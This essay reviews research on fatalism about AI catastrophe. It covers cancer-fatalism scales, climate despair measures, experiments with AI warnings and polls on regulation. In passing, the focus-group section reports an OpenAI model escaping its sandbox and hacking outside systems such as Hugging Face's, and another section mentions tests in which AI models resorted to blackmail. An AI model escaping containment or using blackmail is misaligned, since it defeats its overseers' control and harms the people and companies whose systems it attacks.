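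Some results go the other way. Perfetti describes one study in which fatalistic people said they were more physically active than others, and another in which they had stronger intentions to look after their health. The strongest recent figure linking fatalism to less attention to health comes from *Examining the Impact of Selected Sociodemographic Factors and Cancer-Related Fatalistic Beliefs* (Zaidi, Gazarian and colleagues, 2023). Among Americans over 65, one extra point of fatalism on the US survey items was associated with 36 percent less use of online health services. Using those services is very different from being screened for cancer, and the items included the ones about death and confusing advice.

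On this evidence, a fatalism score predicts only weakly and unreliably what a person will do about cancer, even though researchers designed the scales for cancer.

### Poverty, access and saving face

Perfetti's main objection is that fatalistic answers may be a result of people's circumstances more than a cause of their behaviour. Poor people who cannot get to a doctor until they have symptoms are often treated too late, and their neighbours conclude that cancer is fatal. In the Chinese sample, patients with only primary schooling averaged 3.74 out of 5 for fatalism and graduates averaged 2.69. When the women in Tabriz named the main barriers to having a mammogram, a third of the answers were lack of time and almost a fifth were cost. Afaya and colleagues found that women with a health facility in their community had twice the odds of having been examined.

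People may also say fatalistic things that they do not fully believe. Nancy Schoenberg and Elaine Drew did 18 months of fieldwork in rural Kentucky and concluded that women there used fatalistic talk as an acceptable way to speak about hardship and fear of bad news, without believing that the outcome was fixed. Other patients used it to save face, because nobody could blame them for an illness that was bound to come. Perfetti also criticises researchers who label people fatalistic on thin evidence. One study applied the label to women who rated their chances of surviving breast cancer as "fair" or "poor". Pollsters would make the same mistake if they treated a high p(doom) as fatalism.

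Defenders of the scales can reply that income did not explain away Powe's original result. They can also cite a 1999 experiment in which Powe and Weinrich tried to lower fatalism among older people in the rural American South. They randomly assigned senior citizens' centres, so that 42 people watched a video built around the message that God wants people to live, and 28 watched a standard American Cancer Society video about bowel cancer. Everyone got a free test kit. In the first group, fatalism scores fell more and knowledge of bowel cancer rose more. A video cannot make anyone richer or bring a clinic closer, so the scores must reflect something besides circumstances.

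The same experiment also supports Perfetti. More than 60 percent of people in both groups used the free kit, and the group that became less fatalistic was no more likely to use it. The experiment was small, with 70 people, and because everyone had a kit, it can't show how many would have taken the test without one. But it gives no sign that lowering fatalism changed behaviour, and it is compatible with the view that many people simply needed to be given the test.

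These objections apply differently to AI. Poverty matters less, because rich and poor people are almost equally unable to prevent a catastrophe by themselves. Saving face also matters less for most people, since few feel guilty for having failed to regulate AI. People who work at AI companies are an exception. An engineer who says that somebody else would build it anyway may be stating a fatalistic belief, making an excuse, or both.

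### Four cancer items rewritten for AI

Suppose two people, Nadia and Owen, answer four statements adapted from the cancer questionnaires. Nadia volunteers for a campaign. She puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 40 percent as things stand and 5 percent under an enforced treaty. Owen puts it at 20 percent in both cases, because he thinks that the outcome depends on whether very capable AI can be controlled, and that no law can change this. Subtracting the second estimate from the first, as in the previous section, gives a perceived preventability of 35 points for Nadia and zero for Owen.

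| Cancer item | AI version | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person meant to get cancer "will get it no matter what they do" | If AI is going to cause a catastrophe, it will happen no matter what people do | No | Yes |
| "If someone has cancer, it is already too late to get treated" | Now that companies are building advanced AI, it is already too late to prevent a catastrophe | No | No |
| "There's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer" | There's not much you can do to lower the chances of an AI catastrophe | Yes | Yes |
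| "When I think about cancer, I automatically think about death" | When I think about advanced AI, I automatically think about human extinction | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **2** | **2** |

The campaigner and the fatalist get the same score. Owen says no to the second statement because he thinks nothing has been decided yet. Nadia says yes to the fourth because she thinks about extinction every day, which is why she volunteers. She says yes to the third because she takes "you" to mean herself, and one volunteer can do very little.

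The third item fails for AI because it measures self-efficacy, which suits cancer, where a person can give up smoking or go for a test. Changing "you" to "governments" makes Nadia say no, and dropping the fourth item removes her other point, so she now scores 0 out of 3 while Owen still scores 2. The repaired scale separates them, but its third item now measures collective efficacy, and the alphas and screening studies of cancer research provide no evidence about how well that item works. Esparza's general scale would not fill this gap, because its items are mostly about what happens to "me". The researchers discarded one of the few items about a shared fate, which stated that it "doesn't matter who is in political power" because God decides what happens to a country. They thought it was too specific to one topic.

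The first item has a flaw that rewording only partly fixes. A literal-minded reader may agree that if something is going to happen then it will happen, whatever she thinks about AI. People who see no danger have no sensible answer. Unsure respondents can also distort the results. In the British study, Vrinten and colleagues counted "not sure" as a no, and on the item about treatment coming too late, 41 percent of Pakistani women were not sure. Among those who gave a definite answer, 46 percent agreed. Uncertainty about AI is surely at least as common, so how researchers count it could change the result by more than any real difference between groups.

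The second item raises a harder problem. Doctors know that early treatment of many cancers saves lives, so answering yes is a mistake, and Powe's video could try to correct it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether it is too late to prevent an AI catastrophe, so researchers could still measure the belief, but they could not treat a high score as an error or assume that teaching people the facts would lower it.

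A fatalism scale for AI would be hard to check against behaviour. Cancer researchers can ask whether a woman has had a mammogram. The nearest equivalents for AI are writing to a legislator or joining a campaign, which most people, fatalistic or not, never do about any issue. Researchers also have no agreed score at which fatalism begins. *Evaluating Fatalism Among Breast Cancer Survivors in a Heterogeneous Hispanic Population* used Esparza's scale but had to create its own bands of 6–12, 12–21 and 21–30, which overlap at 12 and 21.

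### Scales for climate change and for AI

Climate researchers have scales that are closer to what a study of AI fatalism would need. Their Climate Change Despair Scale has four items with seven-point answers, including the statement that the problem is so complex that "we will never be able to solve it". *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* used it alongside an eight-item hope scale with an alpha of 0.75, which includes "If everyone works together, we can solve the problems caused by climate change." Both statements use "we", so they measure collective efficacy. On both scales, people can answer that they do not see climate change as a problem, and the researchers leave those people out of the analysis. An AI version could use both features, and Nadia and Owen would probably score at opposite ends of it.

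Despair is not quite the same as fatalism, since a person can despair of a solution because they think politicians are lazy. In *Judgments and beliefs about climate change*, Hilbig (2024) also criticizes the striking variety of scales used in climate research, many of which have poor or unknown statistical properties.

A single poll question can be enough to count fatalists, as long as it asks directly about action. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* surveyed 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025. Only 11 to 12 percent believed that climate action no longer matters, but respondents guessed that 42 percent of Canadians did. If people misjudge one another as badly over AI, some may be giving up because they overestimate how many others have. Climate surveys have also examined whether fatalism weakens support for policy.

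Nobody appears to have built or validated a scale of fatalism about AI. The nearest validated instrument, from *Dark Future* (2025), measures belief in conspiracy theories about AI. Its scores correlate with anxiety about AI and with anomie, the sense that society has lost its rules and purpose. That could describe some fatalists, but Owen doesn't believe in a conspiracy. There is some precedent for using fatalism items outside medicine. Shen and Condit argue in *On Measurement Instruments for Fatalism* that beliefs about predetermination, luck and pessimism can be extended from health to life in organisations. An AI scale would need separate items for "it was always going to happen" and "it is too late", and would have to name governments or companies where the cancer items use "you". The answers would also need to be checked against each person's estimates of the risk with and without action.

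## Do experiments with AI warnings show people giving up or turning away?

Experiments with warnings of AI catastrophe have found few readers giving up or turning away, but hardly any of the researchers looked for this. Nearly all of them tested whether a warning makes people more worried, and it usually does, by a little. Suppose Marta, the nurse who decided that companies would build the AI whatever anyone did, and Daniel, who muted the word "AI" on his phone, had taken part. Marta would have given a high estimate of the risk afterwards, and the researchers would have counted that as a success. Daniel would probably have closed the browser before the last question, so his response would be missing from the results.

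### Do warnings raise concern?

The earliest tests date from the first months of 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, some American and some Dutch. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The surveys had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the survey was for. Alexia Georgiadis, who ran the surveys, also recorded "no effect" for anyone whose estimate stayed the same or fell. She therefore gave the same code to a man who dropped from 20 percent to zero because the article annoyed him as to people whose estimates didn't change.

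Three years later, a study with the same design found a rise of almost the same size in a very different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took counterarguments and common questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in forms both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 54 didn't change it and six lowered it.

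The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine going up and none going down. Of the ten self-described experts, two went down and none went up. The form had no question about reasons, so those two may have been defending themselves against a frightening idea, or they may have found Kestin's counterarguments better than Soares's replies.

Few people who can't bear to think about human extinction are likely to spend an evening at a talk about it. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and that people who had just heard a speaker argue for a high number may have felt some pressure to give one.

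In their main question, the researchers also told people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They did not ask for the risk if governments did intervene, so the answers cannot show how preventable people thought the danger was.

The largest experiments had proper control groups. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three of them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May and 4,800 Americans in June. They wanted to test the argument, made by critics of AI doom messages, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that already exist, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The control group saw no headlines. The other participants saw five headlines with opening lines, all on one theme, which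 was either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed well above concern about extinction in every group. The distraction hypothesis matters here because somebody who copes with a warning by shutting out AI altogether ought to become less concerned about its present harms too. The May result fit this pattern: readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In June, with more participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, so the May result was probably noise.

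*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, responding to the paper by saying he had been wrong. He had already changed his mind more than a year earlier. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether extinction warnings draw institutions' funding and attention away from present harms.

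Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but none of them was resignation or avoidance. Their samples were large enough to detect a small group of people giving up if they had measured it.

### Do readers lose faith in remedies?

Johanna Roniger came closer to asking this question in an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford in 2023 or 2024. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One read nothing about AI risk. The others each read an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

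The fear article raised estimates of extinction risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article, on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The share of people answering "extremely low" fell to a third of the control group's, and the share answering "extremely high" rose from 2 to 9 percent. Most of this effect came from readers' fear, but it was weakened because they found the fear article less credible than the others.

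Witte's model predicts that a frightening article with no remedy will make convinced readers less willing to act, but Roniger's readers became more willing. Those who read the fear article supported a federal regulator for AI more than the control group did, and they gave the most support of any group to a six-month pause in development. They were also slightly more likely to say they would look for information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months.

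These results fit the rival account, in which fear mostly motivates people, but they are a weaker test of it than they appear, because asking people whether they support a policy suggests a remedy to them. Roniger's readers may have finished the fear article with no idea what could be done, but two minutes later they were answering questions about a regulator and a pause. To learn how a warning without a remedy affects people, a researcher has to ask about hopelessness before asking about policies.

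Roniger did ask readers how effective regulation would be, a question about response efficacy. Support for regulation was highest after the hope article, though the three articles did not differ significantly in the support they produced. She attributes the higher support at least partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work and to their finding the article more credible. But she did not randomly assign that confidence, so people who already liked regulation may have said that it works for that reason. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter on her results also pointed out that with one article per emotion, some other feature of an article could explain the differences.

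The clearest sign of lost confidence comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions and found that it barely does. To check that a single reading session could shift anyone's views, the study also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet containing extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm. Their answers about testing were about 37 times more likely if confidence had changed than if it had not.

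Losing faith in one remedy is not the same as fatalism. A reader who decides that testing is inadequate may instead campaign for governments to ban the most dangerous systems. Some of the drop may also come from the survey's design. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, and the second set may have invited gloomier answers. The 718 people who read neutral texts could have served as a comparison, but the researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers. They have published their data, so someone could still make that comparison.

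### Unconvinced or defensive?

Many people carry on as before after reading a warning about AI. They may be reacting defensively, or the warning may be weak. A weak warning leaves readers about where they would have been without it, whereas a defensive reaction should lower something such as their estimate of the danger, their belief that anyone can prevent it or their willingness to hear more, compared with people who never saw the warning. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people various dates, from 2026 to 2060, for the arrival of AI capable of transforming the economy. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an earlier date made people slightly more anxious and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, which does not suggest a defensive reaction.

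That distinction is a problem for the best-known claim that people defend themselves against AI doom messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

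Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. But a forced choice can only rank messages against one another. In the simplest scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as the most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as the least, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Some theme must score below zero even if every message would have made people more willing to act. The test had no comparison group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether the existential-risk messages repelled people, had no effect on them or persuaded them somewhat less than the others did.

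The rankings also fit the theory badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet they ranked in the middle. Children was one of the two best themes, even though focus group participants kept connecting AI's dangers for children with the suicides of two teenagers who had been using chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, both themes should have done poorly. Defenders of the theory could reply that it concerns one's own death, which would explain the result on children but not the one on weapons. A simpler explanation is that people found extinction remote or implausible. Trippenbach and colleagues propose versions of this, such as the difficulty of relating to an unprecedented danger, and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management plays a role in reactions to AI.

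Focus groups in the summer of 2026 provide rare evidence of people rejecting an AI doom message and then accepting a revised one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which a message-testing firm played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Listeners saw the warnings as conjecture.

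By the August sessions, details had emerged of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe began to seem plausible to them.

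People who reject a warning to protect themselves from fear should resist a more frightening version at least as strongly. These listeners accepted the warning when the evidence improved, which suggests that the July groups had mostly been unconvinced. The comparison is loose because different people attended each round, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures. Both scripts also recommended government measures, and participants in the first round supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Liberals in August came closest to resignation. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some expected companies to flout any rules or officials to enforce them badly.

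### What an average can hide

Suppose that 1,000 people read a warning and then rate their support for a treaty from 1 to 7. The warning raises the support of 850 of them by 0.4 points. The other 150 are so disheartened that theirs falls by a full point. The average change is

(850 × 0.4 − 150 × 1) / 1,000 = +0.19.

Researchers could correctly report that warnings modestly increase average support even if one reader in seven had started to give up. They could not identify those readers, because nobody can observe what a person who read the warning would have said without it.

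The spread of answers gives a little evidence about denial. In Roniger's experiment, the control group was three times as likely as the fear group to call the risk "extremely low". If the shares were 9 percent and 3 percent, at most 3 percent of the fear group could have switched to that answer because of the article. Even that would require all 9 percent who would otherwise have chosen it to have moved up. So the fear article drove few people into outright denial. The article could still have moved some people from 5 to 3. The spread of answers also can't identify people who gave up, since they would have no reason to lower their estimates. Marta would be among the 9 percent who answered "extremely high".

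Researchers can also report how many people moved each way, so that readers can see whether anyone became less concerned. In a pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked 100 participants how reading one of four texts had affected their concern about catastrophe. Two said they were less concerned, 19 reported no change and 79 were more concerned. However, Wilson offered one answer for "less concerned" and three for degrees of "more", which gave participants a strong hint towards "more", and 20 of them were friends and family.

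People who leave a talk early are harder to count. At Harvard, 129 people filled in the form before the talk, and 40 of them did not fill in the one afterwards. The share of the 129 who lowered their estimate was therefore between 5 percent, if none of those 40 did, and 36 percent, if all of them did. It was probably nearer 5 percent, because 24 other people filled in only the second form, so many people skipped a form for reasons unrelated to fear. But the 40 would include anyone who filled in the first form and then left early because the talk upset them.

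Online experiments can hide avoidance because they pay people to stay. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for reading three articles and answering questions, and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Someone who skimmed the Doomsday packet to avoid its contents would probably have failed. At most three of the 100 people given that packet were dropped, compared with 82 of the 800 given the four neutral packets. The comparison is rough because the packets had different comprehension questions, but it gives no sign that people avoided the frightening one. The experiment doesn't show what people would have done with the same articles on their own phones, unpaid.

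### What a better experiment would measure

The table lists what each study recorded about the three reactions.

| Study and fieldwork | Resignation | Avoidance | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, early 2023 | No | No | No (it coded falling estimates as "no effect") |
| Roniger, 2023 or 2024 | Partly: whether regulation would work | Partly: intention to read or talk about the risks | Partly: credibility of the article |
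| Hoes and Gilardi, February–June 2024 | No | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | No | No | Partly: choice of least compelling message |
| Hou and colleagues, January–May 2026 | Partly: confidence in safety testing | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | No | No | Partly: number of falling estimates |
| Engagious, July–August 2026 | Only in participants' remarks | No | Partly: reactions to the scripts |

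No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read a warning of AI catastrophe and then measured fatalism, avoidance and denial. Researchers in related fields already have most of the tools to do so. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, a 2026 experiment on political campaigns that use AI to contact voters, asked 1,800 Americans three questions about avoiding future campaigns and four about avoiding political conversations. Respondents answered each set consistently (alphas of 0.90 and 0.88), so surveys can reliably measure self-reported avoidance.

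*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* measured defensive reactions to pictures of climate disasters by asking people whether they felt that somebody was trying to limit their freedom to decide for themselves. The pictures increased this feeling, about twice as much when people suspected that AI had made them. People who felt it more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were less willing to make sacrifices for the climate. A similar study of AI warnings would need to ask whom people are angry with, because anger at the person giving the warning suggests defensiveness, while anger at AI companies may lead people to protest.

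Researchers could detect resignation by asking people to estimate the risk with and without government action, first a week or two before the warning and again after it. That would show whose estimates had changed, without the pressure to report a change that comes from answering the same questions twice within an hour. They could observe avoidance by letting participants choose, at the end of the session, between another short article on AI risk and one on a different subject for the same pay. They would also need to count the people who quit partway through the session, separately for each text.

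The texts participants read matter as much as the questions they answer. At a minimum, one group should read a warning with no remedy, a second the same warning with a credible remedy, and a third something unrelated to AI. If Witte is right, people who read the warning with no remedy should end up more fatalistic and more avoidant than those who read nothing about AI. Researchers have measured confidence in collective action on AI, but in studies of hopeful messages. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* covers two experiments on whether this confidence altered the effect of telling people that scientists agree about AI's benefits.

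Such an experiment would have to be large. For the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of fatalists from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Say that 10 percent of those who read nothing about AI think a catastrophe cannot be prevented, close to the share of Canadians who think climate action no longer matters. With 300 people in each group, as in Roniger's experiment, researchers could reliably detect a rise only if the warning pushed the share to about 18 percent. With 1,200, as in the last Zurich experiment, they could detect a rise to about 14 percent. Detecting a rise to 12 percent would take nearly 4,000 people per group.

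## Does fatalism about AI lower support for regulation?

Nobody appears to have measured whether people who think AI catastrophe cannot be prevented support AI regulation less than others do. Research on related beliefs has found that people who expect AI to do a lot of harm want more regulation than optimists do, and that people who think climate change is unstoppable do less about it. Both patterns could hold for AI, because a person can expect harm without thinking it unavoidable.

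### The argument and its rival

Campaigners worry about people like Marta, the nurse who deleted her letter to her member of parliament. They argue that Marta thinks an AI catastrophe will happen whatever governments do, so she expects rules on AI to leave the risk unchanged. They also assume that she wants rules only because they might reduce that risk, and that people stop asking for things they think are useless. If all of this is true, Marta will stop supporting regulation.

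The second premise follows from the first, but the other two are doubtful. Rules on AI can also protect jobs, children and privacy, and someone who has given up on preventing extinction may still want them for those reasons. Participants in the Engagious focus groups wanted rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The last premise probably holds when asking takes an evening or costs money, but telling a pollster that one favours regulation takes almost no effort, so Marta may say yes simply because she is angry with the companies.

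The argument can be put as a sum:

value of a rule = (fall in the risk of catastrophe × how bad a catastrophe would be) + other benefits − costs.

For Marta the part in brackets is zero, so she will oppose a rule only if its other benefits are smaller than its costs. Fatalism should therefore reduce support most for measures with no other purpose, such as a treaty against superintelligence, and very little for rules that protect children from chatbots. A poll that asks about "regulating AI" in general combines both kinds of measure.

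People often argue instead from the premise that harm is certain. This argument is much weaker, because someone may think harm is almost certain as things stand and still think a treaty would prevent it.

Under the rival account, pessimism raises support for regulation. People expect the worst because they think companies will cut corners unless somebody stops them, and that only the state has the power to do so. The worse they expect companies to behave, the more they want the state to act.

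### Pessimists want more regulation

Survey evidence fits the rival account well. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 American adults what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 83 percent of those who expected a "very negative" impact answered "too little", compared with 57 percent of those who expected equal good and bad effects and 43 percent of those who expected a "very positive" impact. Among all adults, the figure was 65 percent. When the center repeated the question in June and July, it was 68 percent, a rise small enough to be chance.

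These figures do not measure fatalism, since a person who expects a very negative impact may think it wholly preventable. The regulation question is also about what the government has done so far. Someone who thinks governments could have prevented a catastrophe by acting in 2020, but that it is now too late, would answer "too little" and count among the 83 percent, even though they no longer see any use in new rules.

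The other 17 percent do set a rough limit on how many people the campaigners' argument can describe. Since 22 percent of adults expected a very negative impact, those who expected it and did not answer "too little" make up about 4 percent of all adults, or some 50 of the people interviewed. If one adult in ten were a fatalist who expected very negative effects, at least six in ten of these fatalists would have answered "too little". So either few Americans are fatalists with such dark expectations, or most such fatalists still criticise the government for inaction. The limit does not cover fatalists who expect the catastrophe more than ten years from now, because they could have given any answer about AI's impact.

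Fear of losing control of AI is also associated with support for stricter rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) models the links between answers to a survey that included questions on EU rules. It estimates that the probability of strong concern about AI becoming uncontrollable is 59.8 percent among people who think current regulation is not strict enough, compared with 28.7 percent among those who think it is appropriate. This paper, too, measures concern, so it does not show whether the worried people think stricter rules would keep AI under control.

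A poll of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 comes closer to the question, because it covered both what people want and what they expect. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent wanted AI development to be slow and heavily regulated, while around half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. The campaign group did not publish how the two answers overlap, but 73 and 50 add up to 123, so at least about 23 percent of adults must have given both. Like the voter who thinks that rules would work but that Congress will never pass them, these people wanted strict rules they did not expect to get.

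In the same poll, two-thirds of adults put the chance of "significant harm to humanity" at 61 percent or more if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. The published results include no matching estimate for AI developed with safeguards. A measure of fatalism needs both estimates, because the difference between them shows how preventable each person thinks the harm is.

Doubts about the government do not seem to reduce support for regulation either. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found in a survey of 17 to 23 February 2026 that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In the Annenberg survey, which also began on 17 February, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. Democrats may well distrust the present administration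 rather than government in general, and the parties differ in many other ways. Age gives another rough comparison. Americans over 65 are far more likely than those under 30 to feel that they have little control over AI, but in the summer of 2026 almost equal shares of the two groups, 70 and 74 percent, thought the government had done too little.

No published study appears to relate support for regulation to the belief that AI catastrophe is inevitable. Researchers have related support to party, age and many other factors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models it in seven countries by education, income, occupation and views of AI's risks, among other factors. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses perceived risk and trust to predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced forms of it, based on a survey of 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023.

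### What happens when people read a gloomy forecast

Surveys cannot show whether pessimism causes people to want regulation, but several experiments provide evidence. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, run between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Each person read either nothing or one of three statements about AI and automation by an invented politician. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had its largest effect in Italy (10.8 points) and its smallest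 in Germany (2.7 points, which could be chance).

In another experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) also found that Americans who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation.

These results favour the rival account, but the pessimistic statement in the three-country experiment also gave readers some hope, because the politician ended by promising policies to protect workers. The statement's effect also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the four groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention.

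In March 2024 the political scientists Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into a control group and three groups who read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts taken together increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Shorter timelines generally worried people no more than longer ones. Of the three, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced, perhaps because readers found it more credible.

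A forecast that gives a date presents AI's arrival as settled. If that made people give up, the three groups should have supported limits on automation less than the control group did, but they did not. However, Menon and Zhang did not ask whether people thought the change could be stopped, and two of their three policies make sense even if it cannot. Retraining and a basic income help people live with automation, so a fatalist about automation might want them more than anyone. No policy could help people live with extinction in the same way. People may also respond differently to the forecasts now, because a date two years away no longer sounds far-fetched. The Future of Life Institute found that by autumn 2025, 49 percent of Americans expected AI at the level of human experts within two years.

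Only one of the experiments used a text that its designers called fatalistic, and that text was about bias in AI. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, gave about 500 American adults with management experience two business cases, one about a company considering AI for hiring and one about a lender considering it for loans. In both, the AI treated men and women differently. Between the two cases, a third of the managers read a magazine essay arguing that nobody can rid AI of bias and that companies should avoid it. Another third read an essay arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read nothing.

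Managers who read the fatalistic essay were less willing to recommend the AI (by 0.28 standard deviations) and thought lawsuits more likely. But the essay did not make them more fatalistic about bias. When Cowgill and colleagues told them to imagine that engineers had spent six months on the problem, they were no less likely than other managers to think this would help. The essay seems to have convinced them that AI was risky for the company, but not that the risk could not be fixed.

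The managers could also decline to use the software, which matters for any comparison with AI catastrophe. Someone who believes that advanced AI will do terrible harm if anyone builds it has a reason to support a ban, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. She is a fatalist only if she also believes that somebody will build it whatever governments do, which would make a ban seem useless. The essay on bias argued that the harm was unavoidable but not that the technology was, so it is unsurprising that its readers turned against the technology.

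Some conservative men in the August 2026 focus groups doubted that anyone could stop the technology. They worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. But according to Engagious, most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which they preferred to U.S. regulation alone.

### Getting used to what cannot be changed

Seeing AI as inevitable could also weaken support for regulation without making people despair, because people sometimes come to approve of what they cannot avoid. In 2012 the psychologist Kristin Laurin and two colleagues told participants that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Participants who then read that the limits would definitely come in liked the idea more than people who had heard nothing about the decision. Those who read that the limits would probably come in, but that legislators might still vote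 them down, liked it less. Laurin calls the first response rationalisation, while the second is a form of reactance.

In 2018 she reported three field studies of changes that people already expected, including a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People viewed the changes more favourably soon after they took effect than just before. Apparently, people came to accept a change mostly once they had to live with it, rather than while they were still expecting it.

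Rationalisation should affect people's views of AI differently from resignation. Marta, who is resigned, has stopped asking for rules but is still frightened. Someone who has rationalised the spread of AI should be less worried than before and want fewer rules because they now think AI is fine. Menon and Zhang's readers became slightly more worried after reading that AI was on its way, so they showed no sign of rationalising it.

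Americans have grown angrier about AI as its use has spread. Rutgers University found that the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 percent in November 2024 to 72 percent in the summer of 2026, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. It also found that 59 percent now want strict regulation. Opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026. People who thought no one could control AI's advance would have little reason to oppose a new data centre, although many may object for other reasons, such as electricity bills.

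Laurin's speed-limit experiment suggests that the public's reaction to AI depends heavily on how inevitable people think it is. A company that convinces people advanced AI is certain to arrive may win some acceptance, but one that leaves them thinking it could still be stopped may provoke more opposition than if it had said nothing. Neither prediction carries over easily to extinction, because nobody would survive to get used to it.

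### What climate fatalists do

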